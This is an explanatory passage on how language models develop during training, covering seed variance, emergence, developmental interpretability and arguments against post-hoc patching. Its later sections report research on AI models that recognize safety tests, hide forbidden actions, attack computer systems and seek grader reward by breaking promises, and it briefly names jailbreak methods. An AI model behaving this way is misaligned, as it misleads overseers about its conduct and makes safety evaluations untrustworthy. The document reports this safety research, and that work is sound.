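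With mixed data, the random seed mattered more. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 100% or 0% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Others kept switching between rules, while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Every stable run in this experiment had settled on one of the two rules.

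This complicates any comparison of finished models. If a run is still swinging between rules, its final score depends on when training stops, so an apparent difference between seeds may partly be due to timing. Researchers need checkpoints to distinguish the two effects.

The variety of the data mattered as well as its type. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded statements fixed and changed how many different sentence structures those statements contained. With fewer than five structures, models memorized them and training was stable. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably adopted the grammatical rule. The sentences were artificial and had a vocabulary of 72 words, so these exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to natural text.

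### Sudden abilities as a change in the odds

Researchers who plot an ability against model size usually train one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this can make a gradual change look sudden. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. If *p* is the share of successful runs, then:

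average score = p × average of successful runs + (1 − p) × average of failed runs

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. If the share of successful runs, *p*, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score goes from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher with one run per size will probably see the jump. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs had been rising gradually.

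The two groups remained when a continuous loss replaced exact-match accuracy, so the choice of metric doesn't explain them. Successful runs still first appeared abruptly, when the network reached three layers, and became typical only in larger networks. The results support a minimum network size for an ability, but that minimum may be well below the size at which a single run is likely to show the ability.

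Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a pretrained model. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. At 10%, some scored near 0% and others at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all scored about 25% or more. Chance mostly affected whether a model learned to give a valid answer at all, a much narrower ability than knowing the subject matter.

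### Predicting a rule from attention

If internal structure and behavior are correlated across many training runs, researchers should be able to predict what a new model will do by examining its internal structure. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, with Saphra as senior author) tested this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. The models varied in random seed, depth, width and weight decay, the setting that slowly shrinks all weights.

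In the training data, a string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could classify these strings by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers but are not properly nested, so the two rules give opposite answers. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on strings like those in training, distinguish the positions where there have been more closing parentheses than opening ones. Detecting these positions helps a model check nesting but not count.

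Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires, and 68% of the models that did so had the head. Among 79 models trained to form questions, 76% of those with a comparable head favored the grammatical rule, and 85% of the models that favored the rule had the head. The 76% is only modestly above the rate for all 79 models, which the figures imply was about two-thirds.

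Li and colleagues also predicted which held-out parenthesis models would follow the nesting rule. They scored the predictions by how often a model that follows the rule was ranked above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the attention heads scored 0.85, while those based only on depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. When the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the attention heads gave better predictions, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the training settings.

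Heads that predict whether a model will follow a rule don't necessarily implement that rule. When Li and colleagues made all heads spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another type followed it more. They found this reversal when they classified heads by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as in the prediction test, removing either type tended to make models follow the rule less. In the question models, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without claiming that hair color causes it. Such a correlation is enough for prediction as long as new models resemble the old ones, but it doesn't show what to change in a model to alter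 its behavior.

The same experiment produced a possible vestigial feature in a transformer. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, which they judged with at least 99% accuracy. Many other one-layer models seemed to show this behavior temporarily during training, but none trained with weight decay ended up with it. Li and colleagues suggest that a leftover circuit still operates when the input is unfamiliar. They did not locate the circuit, but the pattern fits the idea that weight decay removes parts the model no longer needs.

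### How alike most runs are

Larger studies of ordinary language modeling have found more stable training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy, internal representations and the timing of learning were similar across ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked and accuracy fell suddenly. Using Hu and colleagues' mapping method, van der Wal and colleagues saw both runs leave the usual path long before their scores dropped. But they could not reliably predict final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which is too late to save much computing time.

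Similar scores can still hide different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, this means they chose the same answer about 62% of the time. These small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from near-guesses rather than from different ways of solving the problem.

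*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* found even closer agreement in the probabilities that models assign to words in natural sentences. These probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across three architectures and six seeds from step 80 onward. The models went through the same phases in the same order, but at different times.

### When chance matters

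These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of test. On ordinary text, models with a low loss must assign similar probabilities, so runs can differ only slightly. The seed can matter much more when several solutions fit the training data about equally well, but the difference shows only on inputs where those solutions disagree. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in the same Qwen models. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had one peak, while the distribution of exam results had two.

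Even when two solutions are possible, the random seed often makes no difference. When Qin and colleagues trained models on data without center embedding, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the grammatical rule. All 60 of Li and colleagues' one-layer models with weight decay learned to count. Chance matters most when the data or the model's size only slightly favors one outcome, or when training is unstable.

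Larger models don't always vary less between runs. With 10% exam questions in the training data, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently learned the answer format, while the smaller one learned it only in some runs. But when Zhao and colleagues trained models to form questions, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, whether it was the right rule or the wrong one.

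A finding about the general course of language learning can therefore rest on a few runs, but a claim about which rule a model will apply to unfamiliar inputs needs many seeds or a direct test of that model. It is uncertain how much this matters for today's largest models. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, and the Qwen models shared nearly all their starting weights, so they can't show how much full training runs at that size would differ.

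## Developmental interpretability and AI safety

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and two colleagues published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda much like Saphra's. They proposed to understand a trained network by following how its structure forms, one sudden change at a time. The agenda followed a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Jesse Hoogland has since pursued the agenda at Timaeus, a research organization.

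According to a footnote in the post, the basic idea isn't new, and Saphra's "Interpretability Creationism" proposes "much the same". In a comment, Hoogland adds that the main difference is his group's emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory defines them. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, later cited the essay and the post together. These citations show that the two groups knew of each other's work, but not that one program grew out of the other.

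Developmental interpretability had a safety goal from the start. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, says the approach aims to build tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of capabilities, particularly dangerous ones. The reasons Saphra gave Quanta for choosing training dynamics did not include safety.

Some researchers now use the term more broadly. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies it to the study of training in general, including work with probes and circuit analysis. Saphra's research fits this broader definition, but it doesn't rely on singular learning theory.

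### What the local learning coefficient measures

Unlike many statistical models, neural networks are "singular", meaning that many different settings of the weights produce the same behavior. Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory to describe how such models learn. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a given solution.

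Start from a set of weights with low loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the two ranges are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. A lower coefficient means that more nearby settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

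The coefficient matters because of a formula for the free energy, which determines how strongly the data favor one region of weights over another:

F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss in the region. The theory assumes an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to all possible weights and concentrates it where F is lowest. In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.45 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, F is 569 for the simple solution and 795 for the complex one. With 10,000 examples, F is 5,092 for the simple solution and 4,961 for the complex one, so the learner now favors the complex solution. The switch happens at about 7,100 examples. It is a phase transition in the theory's sense, and it gives one possible mathematical account of simplicity bias.

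However, this learner switches as it sees more data, whereas real training moves a single set of weights along a slope. Hoogland and colleagues admit that a single training run resembles an individual particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjecture that most sudden changes in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both. At the time, they had verified the details in a very small network. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, calls the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but considers this link one of two key pieces missing from the theory, along with an account of what makes neural networks different from other singular models.

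Researchers have since applied the coefficient to language models. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Filan and Hoogland discuss a refined version, which measures the coefficient for one part of a network at a time, holding the rest fixed, or on one kind of text. Timaeus researchers and their collaborators used it to follow the attention heads of a two-layer, attention-only transformer through training. The heads' coefficients separated as the heads took on different roles, and the researchers found a previously unknown circuit that handles common sequences of words, which they call the multigram circuit. The model was far simpler than a modern language model, but studying its geometry led the researchers to a new mechanism instead of just confirming a known one.

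### Evolution or embryology

Saphra usually starts from a hypothesis about behavior or language, such as the idea that certain attention heads help with grammar, and tests it by comparing checkpoints or changing the training. Researchers in developmental interpretability start instead from the loss landscape and hope its geometry will show them where to look. The two approaches overlap, however. POLCA, a method for finding hidden breakthroughs by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, uses the curvature of the loss, and Juneja and colleagues measured barriers between loss basins in their study of text classifiers.

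The biological analogies lead to different expectations. Saphra compares training to evolution, which leaves behind structures that no longer have a use. Hoogland and colleagues compare it to the growth of an embryo. They note that every mouse is unique but mouse organs fit together in the same way, and they hope networks will likewise develop the same internal structures. Repeated training runs support each analogy in different circumstances. Models trained on ordinary text go through similar stages whatever the random seed, but when two rules fit the data, models from different runs can follow different ones.

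Hoogland and colleagues also compare the history of phase transitions to a transcript of how a program was built, which would help explain the finished program. Vestigial features, such as class-selective neurons in early layers, are a problem for this idea because the transcript would also have to record which parts stopped mattering.

They list four ways the agenda could fail. Important structures might rarely form in phase transitions, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through. Transitions might also involve most of the network at once, or be too isolated to add up to an understanding of the whole. Kangaslahti and colleagues found separate breakthroughs behind a smooth loss curve, which makes the first possibility somewhat less likely. But their results make the second more worrying, because if a 40-million-parameter model has breakthroughs along most of the directions examined,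 a large model may have far too many to inspect.

### Stopping a dangerous change during training

Hoogland and colleagues want to tell safety researchers when and where a network's structure is changing. Ideally, developers could then stop a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the training run. Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger case in a comment on the post. He argues that change is gradual between phase transitions, so observers can see where a model is heading, but their extrapolations fail at a transition.

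This plan needs early warning. Asked about this, Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, said that test performance lags behind a transition and that the learning coefficient seems to reflect it sooner. Murfet did not know whether that was soon enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. The BERT experiments are another reason for caution, because Chen and colleagues got their worst models by changing the training conditions in the middle of a breakthrough.

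The same commenter asked whether such forecasts would also help people build more capable models, but Murfet's reply did not address the question. The concern applies to Saphra's program too. Biderman and colleagues recommend studying training even to people who care only about final performance.

### The case against patching

Biderman and colleagues make the broadest case for this kind of research in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, which the ICML machine learning conference selected for an oral presentation in 2026. The title refers to the film industry's habit of leaving problems for post-production. They argue that AI developers similarly train a model on loosely selected data and then try to remove whatever they dislike.

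One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. Safety fine-tuning is also brittle. Researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on harmless data and bypassed it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

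The paper sets three goals, each harder than the last:

- **Predict training:** forecast a property of the finished model before the run ends, and ideally before it begins.
- **Intervene in training:** notice that a run is going wrong and redirect it.
- **Design training:** choose the desired properties in advance and build a procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can already predict loss fairly well with scaling laws, formulas that relate it to model size and computing power. Other properties, such as which text a model will memorize, are harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which forecasts based on a large model's intermediate checkpoints were more accurate than those based on smaller, fully trained models. The forecasts were still not good enough, and the problem remains open.

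Designing models to have chosen properties is further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as they appear in US labor statistics. Training on pictures with that proportion of women doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. If developers can't yet set one measurable rate, designing a model to be honest is a distant goal. Biderman and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much to expect. In the paper's abstract they hope for training that "more reliably" produces desired properties, but in its conclusion and in the abstract on their conference listing they write of guaranteeing them.

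Biderman and colleagues also insist that these abilities are signs of understanding, not the goal. A formula that predicts a property without explaining it would be the kind of opaque success they oppose. For safety, though, a reliable warning would be useful even if nobody could explain it. The podcast listener's notes suggest Saphra would agree.

### Replies to engineers and safety researchers

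One objection is that AI keeps improving without a deeper theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes have worked, but say they work only in particular cases. They argue that without a predictive theory, developers can't anticipate failures or infer much from success at one scale about the next. Their argument is persuasive about unexpected failures, but it doesn't show that studying training will produce the missing theory at a cost developers would accept.

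Safety researchers object more urgently that companies are already deploying models, and there may be no time to wait for a science of training. The paper calls this concern legitimate and says that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but that training research should supplement them. It also says that recurring problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) result directly from trying to fix models after training. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Patches have been brittle, so patching hasn't solved the problem, but this doesn't show that better-designed training would solve it.

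Saphra's support for the paper's position does not mean rejecting safety work. According to its acknowledgments, Saphra has a technical AI safety research grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the paper, Saphra and five co-authors complain that commercial needs and "anxieties about advanced AI" push interpretability toward explaining single outputs of finished models. They are criticizing a way of doing safety research, not the concern behind it.

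### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests connected to the real goal.

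Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and misbehavior rose to about 8%. They were working on a finished model and didn't know how the recognition had developed, but they still corrected a misleading safety result before release.

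Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many separate features. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and improved technical scores, but learned little about whether the tools were useful. When they tested the practical prediction that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, it mostly proved false.

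These criticisms are compatible with studying training, but they mean that researchers should show what their explanations are good for, as some of Saphra's work already does. Li and colleagues, for example, compared their predictions from attention heads with predictions from the training settings alone. Without this comparison, the heads would have seemed more useful than they were.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that demanding a route to impact discourages important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, but the first argument would justify any curiosity-driven research, so it only weakly supports studying training dynamics in particular.

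Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Their criteria are how concretely a paper describes an action and how well it tests whether the action helps. They still see exploratory work as essential.

By this standard, the BERT intervention is concrete but only partly validated, since its benefit did not last. Because retraining is expensive, Orgad and colleagues also count precise repairs to finished models among the field's most actionable results, though they consider them not yet fully practical. Their view is harder to reconcile with the title of *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* than with its argument, which allows patches as long as researchers also look for the causes.

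Anthropic's priorities have moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their reasoning, so developers can learn less by reading what they write. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the team needs to find out why.

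In these investigations, researchers often ask what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation prompted the action. Biderman and colleagues consider such questions useful but scientifically limited. But Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to anticipate how training will shape alignment, which is close to Biderman and colleagues' first goal. Companies have a practical reason to ask where past incidents came from, because they want to prevent new ones.

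### Access to large models

Most of the evidence for Saphra's approach comes from small models, many of them trained on artificial tasks. Orgad and colleagues list small models and simplified tasks among the reasons interpretability has had little practical effect. They also point out that interpretability researchers often cite the risks of the most powerful models, while most of their methods need weights that companies keep private. Studying training also requires checkpoints and data, and often the means to repeat part of the run.

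Outside researchers can do some of this with open models. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open data and tools for preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse responses. Goodfire predicted changes in behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. This is close to what Biderman and colleagues are asking for, although preference training is only the last part of a model's training.

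Researchers mostly depend on the companies for access to the largest models. The limitation is therefore partly due to restricted access rather than the method, as a study of OpenAI's o3 shows.

### Reward-seeking in one training run

OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model, partly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Such a model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

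Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI separated them by changing the model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. The checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

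| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the method to work, the documents must describe opposing preferences, because if they described only the grader's wishes, a well-meaning model might infer that users wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

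Results from 14 coding tests make it less likely that a late checkpoint simply responds more strongly to any new document. On average, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferred coding style over that of users or leaders, while its choices between other parties changed little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint well below its normal rate of promise-breaking, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general, so the absolute rates are less informative than the differences between them.

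Testing only the late checkpoint would have revealed reward-seeking, but not that it had grown during reinforcement learning. The comparison between checkpoints is Saphra's checkpoint test applied to a much larger model by researchers outside Saphra's group. But it measures behavior, not internal structure. It also follows a single run, and can't show how much the result depends on chance or which part of the training caused the change.

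Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments where cheating is easier from those where it is harder, and that this distinction grows during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. Chen and colleagues used much the same approach on BERT, following a structure through training and then intervening on it.

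Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework to study why such traits spread. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more common from those that make it less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026, lead author Teun van der Weij) reports tests of the framework on several models and reinforcement learning setups. Saphra's comparison with evolution fits reinforcement learning better than it fits ordinary text prediction, because a model produces varied responses and the rewarded ones become more frequent. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Developers could test this on a large model by repeating a training run with more or less varied tasks, but few people outside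 the companies can afford to do so.
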